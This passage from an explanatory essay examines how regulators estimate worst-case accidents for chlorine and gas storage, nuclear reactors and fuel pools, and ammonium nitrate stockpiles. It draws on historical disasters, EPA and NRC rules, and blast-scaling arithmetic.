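One reason is that 1 psi damages houses and breaks windows but seldom kills people directly. Another is that blast distance grows with the cube root of the quantity, so five and a half times as much gas reaches less than twice as far. The tanks also burst one after another over the same streets. That must have made escape much harder for residents, but it brought relatively few new people into range, apart from those hit by flying tanks, some of which landed more than a kilometre away. San Juanico is therefore weaker evidence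 against the rule than it first appears, because although the rule badly underestimated the quantity, quantity has only a modest effect on how far a fire or explosion reaches.

Leaving out the other vessels matters more for toxic gas. In EPA's chlorine table, gas released in a town reaches 14 miles from a 90-ton rail car and 1.3 miles from the one-ton cylinder, so the area grows slightly faster than the quantity. If a fire opened all ten cylinders at the waterworks within the same ten minutes, the circle would cover at least ten times the area and, at the same population density, contain about 270,000 people.

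The strict choice of concentration, three parts per million, makes up for some of this. According to the figures EPA used for its thresholds, a healthy worker could escape from ten times that level within half an hour without lasting harm. Using the lower level makes the area roughly ten times larger, which is about enough to offset leaving out the other nine cylinders. But it would not offset leaving out ninety-nine, and EPA did not choose the concentration for this purpose.

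### Adding up a whole site

Under the European Union's Seveso III directive, the unit is the whole site. The operator adds up everything present or expected, along with anything that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control, as dioxin did at Seveso. These are some of the current thresholds:

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 50 | 200 |
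| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Arsenic trioxide | none | 0.1 |

(Marshall's complaint about arsenic still applies, since the upper limit for the trioxide is 1/250 of the limit for chlorine.)

A site can fall under the directive even if each of its stocks is below its threshold. The operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the fractions for substances with the same type of hazard. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the lower-tier duties apply. The San Juanico site held 30 times the upper-tier quantity.

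The directive also covers domino effects, in which an accident at one site sets off another at a neighbouring site. National authorities must identify groups of sites whose proximity and stocks could make an accident more likely or more serious. The operators in each group must then exchange information and take their neighbours into account in their safety plans.

The European total determines which duties apply, much as the American threshold does, so it is not directly comparable to the American worst case. Nobody has to assume that the whole stock escapes at once. An upper-tier operator describes possible major accidents in a safety report, but the directive has no standard formula for the size of the release. The American method is cruder, but two people who apply it to the same tank should get nearly the same answer.

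### Whether the figures inform or mislead

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the American figure is one scenario with a consequence and no likelihood. A tank that might fail once in a million years gets the same circle as one that is rusting through. It isn't a ceiling either, because EPA defines the worst case as the failure of one vessel or pipe, and a real accident need not stop there. (Reactor designers had a similar difficulty with accidents they called "credible".)

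Industry complains that the figures are too alarming. The Chlorine Institute, a trade association, uses EPA's assumptions in its guide for local planners, *Guidance on Estimating the Area Affected by a Chlorine Release*, but warns that most of them are "highly unlikely to occur". EPA partly agrees. Its *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000) says that the agency's simple methods may overestimate distances and that more complex models may give shorter ones. Operators must also file a less extreme scenario, for which EPA's tables assume a wind twice as strong and air that mixes more readily.

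Campaigners are more worried about complacency. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* puts the number of Americans living under the threat of chemical disasters at more than 175 million. However it was calculated, that total must combine many sites, and a single accident could reach only a small share of those people. A single tank can still disrupt many lives without killing anyone. LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, an opinion piece, describes a tank near Los Angeles that was at risk of exploding over a Memorial Day weekend and forced 50,000 residents to leave.

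Both complaints have some merit. The circle helps a fire chief decide which schools to include in an evacuation plan, and for that purpose it is better to draw it too wide than too narrow. But it is a poor estimate of how many people would die, and treating it as the most harm a site could do would be a mistake.

### The dispute over safer technology

A firm that files a worst case does not have to make it smaller. EPA had long encouraged firms to hold less of a hazardous substance or switch to a safer one, without requiring it. In 2012 a coalition of 54 organisations and individuals petitioned the agency to require safer technology where feasible. A January 2017 rule included some such requirements. The first Trump administration repealed most of the new accident-prevention measures in 2019, and the Biden administration restored many of them in 2024.

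According to Sidley's *U.S. EPA Issues Latest Proposal to Amend the Risk Management Program* (2026), the 2024 rule requires refineries, chemical plants and makers of coal products to study safer technologies and alternatives at least once every five years. Some of them, including refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, must also adopt at least one safety measure. They can do this without reducing their stock of hazardous material, by using a passive barrier or a combination of active and procedural safeguards.

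On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to remove most of these requirements. Only newly designed and built processes would need a study, and no firm would have to adopt the measures its study identified. EPA estimates that the proposal would save firms about $235 million to $240 million a year. The largest single saving, $169 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate, would come from firms no longer having to put safer measures in place. The agency argues that the 2024 requirements duplicate workplace safety rules and that no specific data show they would reduce accidental releases. According to Sidley, it also notes that accident rates have kept improving.

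Opponents cite a different trend. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*, a July 2026 headline digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The two claims may rest on different periods or definitions, but both concern the frequency of accidents. Halving the contents of a tank might halve the largest possible release without changing the number of leaks, and a few years of accident counts would be very unlikely to show that benefit.

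The evidence from places that already require such studies is encouraging but limited. EPA noted in 2014 that New Jersey had reviewed 85 reports and found that about 48 percent of facilities had adopted safer measures or planned to. This shows that many firms could find something to improve, but it doesn't show that the improvements prevented any deaths. The same document cites the 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Federal investigators concluded that a more corrosion-resistant steel would have prevented the failure. Better steel would have made the accident less likely without reducing how much hazardous material the equipment held, so "safer technology" in this dispute covers much more than Kletz's advice to hold less.

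The public comment period closed on 11 May 2026. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's 2026 regulatory agenda still lists the change at the proposal stage. Until EPA issues a final rule, the 2024 requirements remain law, and companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with those on safer technology. Sidley expects EPA to finish the rule before then or postpone the deadline, and expects opponents to challenge the rule in court.

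## The maximum credible accident in reactor safety

A nuclear reactor makes most of its hazardous inventory as it runs, unlike a chlorine tank, which holds only what somebody put into it. Each uranium atom that splits leaves fragments called fission products, many of them radioactive. The number of atoms that split each second is proportional to the reactor's thermal power, which is the rate at which it produces heat. Thermal power is about three times the reactor's electrical output. An engineer who knows the reactor's power and the fuel's history can therefore calculate what the core contains without opening it.

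Iodine-131 and caesium-137 are the fission products that matter most. Iodine-131 accounts for much of the early danger and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. In a running reactor it builds up for about six weeks, until it decays as fast as the reactor makes it, so the amount depends on recent power. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and can contaminate land for decades. Very little of it decays while the fuel is in use, so the amount depends on how much energy the fuel has produced in total.

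Engineers measure these stocks in becquerels. One becquerel is one atomic decay per second, and a petabecquerel is 10^15 of them. For a core with a thermal power of 2,546 megawatts, like those at the Surry plant in Virginia, the caesium can be worked out roughly as follows:

1. Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10^−11 joules, so the core needs about 8 × 10^19 fissions a second.
2. About 6 percent of fissions lead to caesium-137, which makes 5 × 10^18 new atoms a second.
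3. With a 30-year half-life, about one atom in 1.4 billion decays each second, so every second of running adds 3.6 × 10^9 becquerels.
4. A year at full power therefore adds about 110 petabecquerels.

*Bounding Radionuclide Release Estimates for a Hypothetical Power Reactor Accident* (Wagner and Leute, 2022), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, gives 305 petabecquerels for this core with heavily used fuel, a little under three years' production.

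The source term is the amount, type and timing of the radioactive material released in an accident. To find the amount, an analyst multiplies the inventory of each element by its own release fraction, since xenon gas escapes far more easily than plutonium. Reactor fuel also supplies some of the dispersive energy that Marshall thought a poison needed. After the reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps producing a few percent of the reactor's full-power heat. If cooling fails, this heat is enough to melt the fuel and drive out the more volatile elements.

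### A maximum with a judgment inside it

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to describe its "maximum credible accident" to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Parillo (2019), in *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria*, defines this as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other that seemed credible in the plant's lifetime. Applicants generally assumed that much of the core melted, but that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, stayed intact and leaked only as much as its design allowed.

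In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the analyst finds the maximum credible accident by discarding every scenario that looks too unlikely and taking the worst of the rest. Unlike a ceiling on severity, which depends only on the hazard, this accident also depends on likelihoods and on who judges them, so two engineers could agree on all the physics and still choose different accidents.

In 1959 the AEC's licensing director complained that applicants' estimates of the maximum credible accident varied widely. The variation came partly from differences in plant design, but more from differences in engineering judgment.

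### WASH-740 and the update that nobody published

In 1957 Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how severe one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated this in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). The report considered a hypothetical reactor of 500 megawatts thermal, which was 30 miles upwind of a major city according to Nuclear Monitor (2007). In the worst case, the reactor lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed.

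WASH-740 estimated that a reactor accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* calls this a maximum credible accident, but licence applicants were using the same phrase for accidents in which the containment held.

The AEC asked experts how likely such a disaster was and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

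Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The estimated death toll had risen thirteenfold, although no one had found a new way for a reactor to fail. Wellock attributes the increase simply to larger reactors, which produced more fission products.

The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these figures in perspective. One contractor, working from very limited operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. In a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that would allow two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 million billion years. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC's regulatory staff considered them useless.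 The AEC released the update only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

### The 1962 siting rule

By then the AEC had stopped leaving the choice of accident to applicants. In 1962 it issued a siting rule along with a technical document, TID-14844, that prescribed the accident to assume. In this accident, the whole core melts, and all the noble gases, half the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solids escape into the containment. In total, about 15 percent of the fission products escape from the core. Half of the escaped halogens then stick to surfaces or settle. The containment stays intact and leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day.

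The applicant had to show that someone standing at the edge of the site for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The rule described 25 rem as the dose a radiation worker might accept in an emergency, once in a lifetime.

These assumptions are pessimistic about damage to the fuel but optimistic about how well the building contains the release. A quarter of the core's iodine is available to leak, and a thousandth of that escapes each day, or one part in 4,000 of the core's iodine. For the Surry core, this is about 0.7 petabecquerels of iodine-131 a day. Later estimates put the total release at about 130 petabecquerels for Fukushima and 1,100 to 1,300 for Chernobyl.

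The AEC knew that worse accidents were possible. Its 1961 draft said that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC left the draft's list of objectives out of the final rule. But it acknowledged in the final rule that accidents worse than the usual upper limit were conceivable, though highly improbable. Partly for that reason, it required a minimum distance between a reactor and the nearest large population centre. Distance limits the number of people in range even if the containment and everything else at the plant fail.

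### The containment stops being the last word

In 1966, experts reviewing proposed reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York realised that a core as large as theirs, if it melted, might melt through its vessel and breach the containment. According to Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, engineers had until then counted on the containment to hold in every case, so even the worst accident would do no harm outside. Afterwards they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

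An Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) task force recommended emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The AEC also shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. Containment and emergency cooling are both engineered limits on accident severity, but containment is mostly passive and cooling is mostly active.

This made the probability estimates far more important, but they were no better than before. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric's figure meant that nobody needed to plan for such an accident, while the staff's meant that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have one every year.

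### WASH-1400 replaces the worst case with a curve

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate probabilities and consequences together. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace the failure of a system back to the failures of its pumps, valves and power supplies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, published the result that October. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, covers 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. Its figures for deaths soon after an accident are:

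| Outcome | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest figure reported | about 1 in a billion |

On these figures, only one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards. The largest toll, 3,300, is almost the same as in WASH-740, although a typical reactor in the new study was about six times as powerful. Rasmussen's team used census data for real sites and allowed for evacuation, and it criticised earlier studies for deliberately maximising the consequences. Its largest reported toll is still not an upper limit, because the method does not rule out a rarer and worse combination of conditions.

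Critics attacked the study's data, its calculations and its comparisons with better-understood risks such as air crashes, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew some of its support. The study had found that core melts were about 50 times as likely as the AEC's usual estimate of one in a million, and that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also in 1979, involved problems of this kind and restored the study's reputation.

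### How much leaves the fuel

While this argument continued, researchers were learning that the 1962 source term, set out in TID-14844, was wrong in important ways. *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1465; Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995) revised its timing, quantities and chemistry. TID-14844 had treated nearly all the iodine as gas. The revision treats 95 percent of it as caesium iodide particles, which can settle inside the containment before they escape.

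The change for caesium was less reassuring. Caesium is a solid, so the old rule released 1 percent of it into the containment. For pressurised-water reactors like those at Surry, the new figures add up to 75 percent. An assumption that regulators had relied on for three decades as a severe case was therefore 75 times too low for the element that matters most for contaminated land. (The old rule was about doses over hours and days, for which iodine and the noble gases matter more.)

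In a later project called SOARCA (State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses), the NRC simulated the more likely kinds of severe accident at Surry and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In a simulation where Surry lost all power and its containment eventually failed, less than 2 percent of the caesium and iodine escaped. In a simulated accident that bypassed the containment, 16 percent of the iodine and 2 percent of the caesium escaped.

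The size of the release depends heavily on when the containment fails, because particles settle inside it before then. The first Surry simulation assumed that the floor under the reactor was limestone concrete, when it was actually basaltic. Correcting this delayed the simulated failure of the containment's steel liner from about 25 hours to about 50, which made the release much smaller even though the inventory was the same.

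### A worked example from Sandia

To get an upper estimate rather than a likely one, Wagner and Leute assume in their severe case that the containment has failed from the start, the plant has no power, and nobody manages to intervene. They call this a "maximum credible initiating event" but treat the initial damage as an unverified assumption, because it is hard to say what could break a reinforced containment without destroying the reactor inside.

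For caesium in the Surry core, the calculation runs:

1. The inventory is 305 petabecquerels of caesium-137.
2. About 25 percent leaves the reactor early in the accident, and another 6 percent later.
3. The damaged building retains a tenth of each, so 23 percent and 5.4 percent escape, or about 28 percent in all.
4. The release is 28 percent of 305, or about 87 petabecquerels.

If the containment is intact at first, about 1.6 percent escapes within seven days, which is 5 petabecquerels.

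| Case | Caesium-137 released (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|
| The whole Surry inventory | 305 |
| Surry, containment failed from the start | 87 |
| Surry, containment intact at first | 5 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 85, give or take 26 |
| Fukushima, 2011, three reactors together | about 6 |

The state of the containment makes a 17-fold difference. The two estimates are close to the releases from the two real accidents, but the match with Chernobyl is partly coincidence. Chernobyl released a larger share of its caesium, 33 to 43 percent, but its stock must have been smaller. Dividing the release by that share gives a stock of roughly 200 to 260 petabecquerels, less than Surry's even though Chernobyl's reactor was a quarter more powerful. Its fuel had produced less energy per tonne. Scaling the Surry figure by power alone would have given 380 petabecquerels, so power is only a rough guide to inventory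 when fuel histories differ.

The figure of 87 petabecquerels is not a firm upper limit either. Wagner and Leute also report more than a thousand Surry simulations in which, on average, about 78 percent of the caesium reached the containment, compared with 31 percent in their own calculation. If a broken building retained a tenth of that, about 210 petabecquerels would escape. Those simulations cover a single type of accident, so they don't show that 87 is wrong, but they do show how much a "bounding" estimate can depend on the choice of release fraction. Only the first row of the table is a physical limit for this core.

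Petabecquerels also don't measure deaths, and experts still dispute how many people low doses of radiation kill. That dispute revived in 2026 when, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), the NRC proposed to drop its 50-year-old principle of minimising exposure.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the fuel pools

At Chernobyl, power surged and an explosion wrecked the reactor and its building. The usual picture of a meltdown assumes a strong building around the reactor, but Chernobyl had no hardened containment. The blast threw about 3.7 percent of the fuel beyond the station boundary, including elements such as plutonium and cerium that normally stay in the fuel even when it melts. A second large release followed about a week later as the graphite and fuel burned.

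Engineers have since modified the remaining reactors of this design, and Wagner and Leute say a repeat is now considered incredible. Their worst case for the design uses the upper release fractions from Chernobyl but leaves out the explosion. Leaving it out may well be reasonable, but it again relies on a judgment that one kind of accident is too unlikely to count.

Fukushima raised a different problem, similar to the one with EPA's single-vessel rule. One earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, so the relevant inventory was the sum of all three. Their combined caesium release was still only about 7 percent of Chernobyl's, or about 2 petabecquerels per reactor. But nearly every nuclear site that Wagner and Leute considered has more than one reactor, and Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine has six. Wagner and Leute don't estimate how many would fail together, so anyone using their figures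 has to decide that and then add up the releases.

The largest stock of radioactive material on a site may be in its used fuel pools. Fuel spends years in these pools, which are usually in an ordinary industrial building outside the containment. The pool at Peach Bottom held about 3.7 cores' worth of fuel. Most of the iodine-131 decays within a couple of months, but the caesium remains. If the water drains or boils away, recently discharged fuel can overheat, and its metal cladding can react with steam to produce hydrogen.

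In NRC simulations without any emergency measures, between 0.6 and 42 percent of a pool's caesium escaped. The result depended mainly on whether burning hydrogen broke open the building, because fresh air then fed the reaction and heated the fuel further. Wagner and Leute assume a pool with three cores' worth of fuel and, for a broken building, a release of 38 percent. With the Surry inventory, that makes:

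3 × 305 × 0.38 = about 350 petabecquerels

This is four times their figure for the reactor, and more than the reactor's entire inventory. The limit for the core was sound, but it didn't cover the used fuel. WASH-1400 had judged accidental releases from used fuel to be unlikely and small. They may be unlikely, because without a leak the water would take more than a week to boil down to the fuel, which gives operators time to add more. At Fukushima the fuel in the pools stayed covered even though hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the buildings. But a large leak could lower the water to the fuel in a few hours.

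### Smaller emergency zones for small reactors

Authorities plan for evacuation and sheltering within about ten miles of a large American reactor. NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) allows developers of small reactors and other new designs to justify a smaller zone. The zone must cover the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release and where people would need to take prompt, planned protective action. The calculation accounts for the source term, the weather and the likelihood of the accident, so the size of the zone still depends on which accidents are considered credible.

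If the zone fits inside the site boundary, the developer does not need the off-site evacuation estimates and public warning arrangements required for a larger zone, according to eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*. The operator must still run drills, recommend protective actions to outside authorities if needed, plan how to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people, and study hazards from neighbouring facilities.

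There is a good case for the rule, because a smaller core has less radioactive material to release and a fixed ten-mile zone gives designers no credit for that. Kletz would probably have liked the incentive to hold less of it. World Nuclear News' *US regulator OKs SMR emergency preparedness rule* reports that all four commissioners who voted on the final rule approved it.

But "small" covers a wide range. For water-cooled reactors, the NRC set the limit at 1,000 megawatts thermal, so the 500-megawatt reactor in WASH-740 would have counted as small. Even a 250-megawatt reactor with fuel like Surry's would hold about 30 petabecquerels of caesium-137. If 28 percent escaped, the release would be about 8 petabecquerels, more than the estimate for all of Fukushima, compared with half a petabecquerel if 1.6 percent escaped. The case for a zone that ends at the fence therefore depends heavily on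 the release fraction, which an analyst has to estimate for designs with little operating history.

One objection is that off-site planning is most useful when that estimate turns out to be wrong. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, made a similar point in the 1960s, when General Electric wanted to rely more on emergency cooling and less on containment and he wanted independent lines of defence that differed in kind. An evacuation plan is one of the few defences that doesn't depend on the reactor behaving as its designers expect. Officials can improvise an evacuation without a plan, but they will probably be slower.

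Small reactors may also be built in groups. Ten 250-megawatt units would together hold about as much caesium as the Surry core. A zone based on a single unit would be too small if one event could damage them all, but adding the units together would exaggerate the danger if they are independent. The inventory alone doesn't show whether one event could damage them all.

The NRC faced this choice before, in the late 1970s, when some of its staff worried that developers could make almost any site look acceptable by adding safety systems to the calculation. A task force recommended fixed distances instead. After many objections to a proposed rule based on that advice, the NRC decided in 1996 to keep calculating doses. It is now rewriting its rules again under a presidential order. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* covers eight proposals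 with comment periods in July and August 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a further package in September that would make more use of estimated risk in reactor licensing.

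## Ammonium nitrate explosions and the size of the stockpile

Explosions of stored fertiliser are a simpler test than reactor accidents of the claim that inventory limits harm. There is no containment to model, the owner usually knows roughly how many tonnes were in the building, and most of the deaths happen at once. These explosions are therefore where we should most expect the size of the stock to determine the death toll.

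Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that contains its own oxygen, so it can react without air. In most fires it only makes the blaze worse, but heat, impurities or a strong shock can sometimes make part of a heap detonate. The shock wave then sets off each layer it reaches before the heap can fly apart, so a whole stockpile can explode almost at once. The release fraction is the share of the stockpile that detonates, and nobody can reduce it once the detonation has started.

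Engineers describe the strength of such a blast by its TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would produce the same effect. According to Exponent, an engineering consultancy, stored ammonium nitrate in past accidents has exploded with the force of 0.1 to 0.4 times its weight in TNT.

### Six fertiliser explosions and a munitions ship

| Accident | Tonnes present | Tonnes thought to have exploded | TNT equivalent (tonnes) | Deaths | Deaths per tonne present |
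|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, 1921 | 4,500 | 300–400 | 1,000 (doubtful) | 507–565 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Texas City, 1947 | 1,800–5,000 | – | – | about 500 | 0.10–0.28 |
| Toulouse, 2001 | 180–270 | – | about 40 | 29–31 | 0.11–0.17 |
| West, Texas, 2013 | 127–145 | up to 27 | 11 (range 5–18) | 15 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Tianjin, 2015 | 800 | up to 800 | 450 (or only 24) | 173 | 0.22 |
| Beirut, 2020 | 2,750 | about 1,000, perhaps all | 465 (range 130–2,000) | more than 200 | at least 0.07 |
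| Halifax, 1917 (munitions) | – | – | 2,900 | about 1,950 | 0.67 per tonne of TNT |

The quantities for Texas City and Toulouse, and everything for West, come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016), converted to metric tonnes. The Halifax figures and the TNT equivalents for Oppau and Toulouse are from Reuters' *How powerful was the Beirut blast?*

A silo at BASF's Oppau works in Germany held a mixture of ammonium nitrate and inert ammonium sulphate. The mixture set hard in storage, so workers loosened it with small explosive charges. *Oppau 1921* (Hörcher, 2016) counts about 20,000 of these blasting operations without a notable incident, and tests had suggested that the mixture could not detonate in the proportions the plant used. Early in 1921 the plant changed its drying process, which made some of the salt more sensitive. The silo blew up in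 the second blasting operation after the change.

An engineer drawing up a hazard inventory for the silo in 1920 would have had good reasons to enter zero. Normally, 20,000 trials without an explosion would be strong evidence that the chance of one was below about 1 in 6,700 per trial, but by September 1921 the silo held a different material from the one tested. Step 1 of the argument was true of the silo throughout, but it was no help to anyone who didn't know that the contents were explosive.

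The crater at Oppau matches an explosion of 300 to 400 tonnes of fertiliser, less than a tenth of the stockpile. That is hard to reconcile with a TNT equivalent of 1,000 tonnes, since the fertiliser is weaker than TNT. The death toll is also uncertain. Hörcher gives 507, while the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, gives 561.

Estimates of the size of the blast at Tianjin, a port in northern China, differ nearly twentyfold. Munich Re's *Explosive mixture* cites the official Chinese investigation's figure of almost 450 tonnes of TNT. ARIA, the French government's accident database, lists two explosions equivalent to 3 and 21 tonnes. The official figure is 0.56 times the weight of the ammonium nitrate, which is above the usual range, but the warehouse also held large amounts of other material. Swiss Re's *Analysis of Tianjin Port Explosion* mentions a few thousand tonnes of flammable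 or oxidising chemicals that should not have been stored together. An inventory of only the ammonium nitrate would therefore have understated the hazard.

### How much of the Beirut stock exploded

Beirut is the best measured of the seven because so many residents were already filming the warehouse fire. *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage* (Rigby, Lodge and colleagues, 2020) used 16 videos to work out when the blast wave reached 38 places in the city. A blast wave starts out faster than sound, and the stronger the explosion, the sooner it reaches a given distance. In one video it travelled 630 metres in 1.28 seconds, a distance sound would have taken about 1.8 seconds to cover. The best fit was 500 tonnes of TNT, with a reasonable upper limit of 1,120 tonnes. The team had first estimated 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes, but lowered this after finding that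 some of the videos had lost frames in transfer to or from social media. *Consequences of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Rigby, Ratcliff and Clarke, 2024) later gave a figure of 465 tonnes.

Other methods give a wider range. Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues (2021), in *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using open access waveform*, combined seismic, sound and satellite data and estimated 130 to 2,000 tonnes. *Beirut Explosion Yield and Mushroom Cloud Height*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimates about 1,400 tonnes from the size of the crater. Its upper bound applies step 1 by treating the whole stock of 2,750 tonnes as TNT. The bound is safe because ammonium nitrate is weaker than TNT.

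Pilger and colleagues take ammonium nitrate to be about half as powerful as TNT, so the full stock of 2,750 tonnes should have produced a blast equivalent to about 1,400 tonnes of TNT. On that assumption, a true figure of 465 tonnes would mean that only about a third of the stock exploded. National Geographic's *The deadly history of ammonium nitrate* similarly reports that a blast of this size would need about 1,000 tons of ammonium nitrate. But 465 is also 0.17 of 2,750, well within Exponent's range for whole stockpiles, so judging by the strength of the blast alone, it is equally possible that the whole stock exploded inefficiently.

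### Cube-root scaling

EPA's formula for the distance to 1 psi is one case of a general rule for the distance at which people feel a given blast pressure:

distance = Z × cube root of the mass

Z is a constant for each level of pressure (17 for 1 psi, in metres and kilograms). Roughly speaking, the cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of its radius. Filling a dome twice as wide with the same energy per cubic metre takes eight times the energy.

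People live on the ground, though, so what matters for casualties is the area, which grows with the square of the distance and therefore with the two-thirds power of the mass. For 1 psi, the figures are:

| TNT (tonnes) | Distance to 1 psi (metres) | Area (square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 340 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 680 | 1.45 |

Storing eight times as much ammonium nitrate doubles the distance that a given blast pressure reaches in an explosion, and so quadruples the area exposed to it. If population density is uniform, four times as many people are at risk, but half as many per tonne.

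The cube root also explains why yield estimates vary so much. A 10 percent error in distance becomes an error of about 33 percent in mass. The highest estimate from Pilger and colleagues is 15 times the lowest, but the two correspond to blast distances that differ by a factor of only 2.5.

### Quantity-distance rules

Rules for storing explosives use this law to set a minimum distance between a store and the nearest house. Read the other way, they limit the stock:

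largest permitted mass = (distance to the nearest house ÷ K)³

K is a constant that depends on how much damage the regulator will accept. Military rules for houses use a value close to 20, with distances in metres and masses in kilograms. If K is 20, a store 400 metres from the nearest house may hold 8 tonnes of TNT or its equivalent. At 200 metres the limit is 1 tonne, and at 100 metres it is 125 kilograms. A smaller constant sets the spacing between stores, to prevent a chain of explosions like the one among the tanks at San Juanico.

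Dividing a stock therefore endangers more land in total but makes the worst single accident smaller, provided that the stores are far enough apart that one explosion doesn't set off another. Eight separate one-tonne stores endanger twice as much land in total as a single eight-tonne store, but any one explosion covers only a quarter of the area.

The fertiliser depot at West opened in 1962, and the town then grew towards it. A block of flats was built in 1979, about 140 metres from where the explosion later happened. With a K of 20, the rule would have allowed roughly 320 kilograms of TNT equivalent at that distance, and the explosion was about 35 times as large. Texas had no state rules on storing ammonium nitrate when the company's insurer inspected the site between 2006 and 2009.

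A rule of this kind lowers the ceiling on accident severity by reducing both the stock and the number of people near it. Like a fill limit on a tank, it needs continued checking, because a legal stock becomes too large as soon as a developer builds closer to it.

### How far the stock set the toll

Deaths per tonne are surprisingly similar across the six fertiliser explosions. They range fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.28, and the upper end is close to the average for chlorine spills. This similarity is partly luck. Oppau falls within the range only because most of the material in its silo did not explode. It killed 1.3 to 1.9 people per tonne that exploded, compared with at most about 0.2 in Beirut.

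The two-thirds rule offers a better test. Suppose the toll at West, 15 deaths from 11 tonnes of TNT equivalent, is typical, and scale it up by area:

| Accident | TNT equivalent assumed (tonnes) | Deaths expected from West | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse | 40 | 35 | 29–31 |
| Oppau | 130–170 | 75–90 | 507–565 |
| Tianjin | 450 | 175 | 173 |
| Beirut | 465 | 180 | more than 200 |
| Halifax | 2,900 | 600 | about 1,950 |

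(The Oppau figure assumes that the salt exploded as efficiently as the fertiliser at West, at 42 percent of the strength of TNT.)

The close match for the three recent accidents is almost certainly partly coincidence. ARIA's estimate of the Tianjin blast lowers the expected toll there to 25, and the range from Pilger and colleagues gives 76 to 470 for Beirut. The places are also very different. West had 2,800 inhabitants, whereas Beirut is a capital city, although much of the circle around its warehouse was sea. Still, the size of the blast seems to indicate whether to expect tens or hundreds of deaths, which the mass of a chlorine release cannot.

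The size of a stockpile indicates much less about the death toll of any one accident. The Chemical Safety Board lists two road accidents from 2004 that each involved about 23 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. The one in Spain killed two people, and the one in Romania killed at least 18. Under the two-thirds rule, a ninefold difference in deaths would require 27 times as much fertiliser. In the same year, a train carrying about 380 tonnes derailed, burned and exploded at Neyshabur in Iran, killing 300 people. That is more than ten times as many deaths per tonne as in Beirut.

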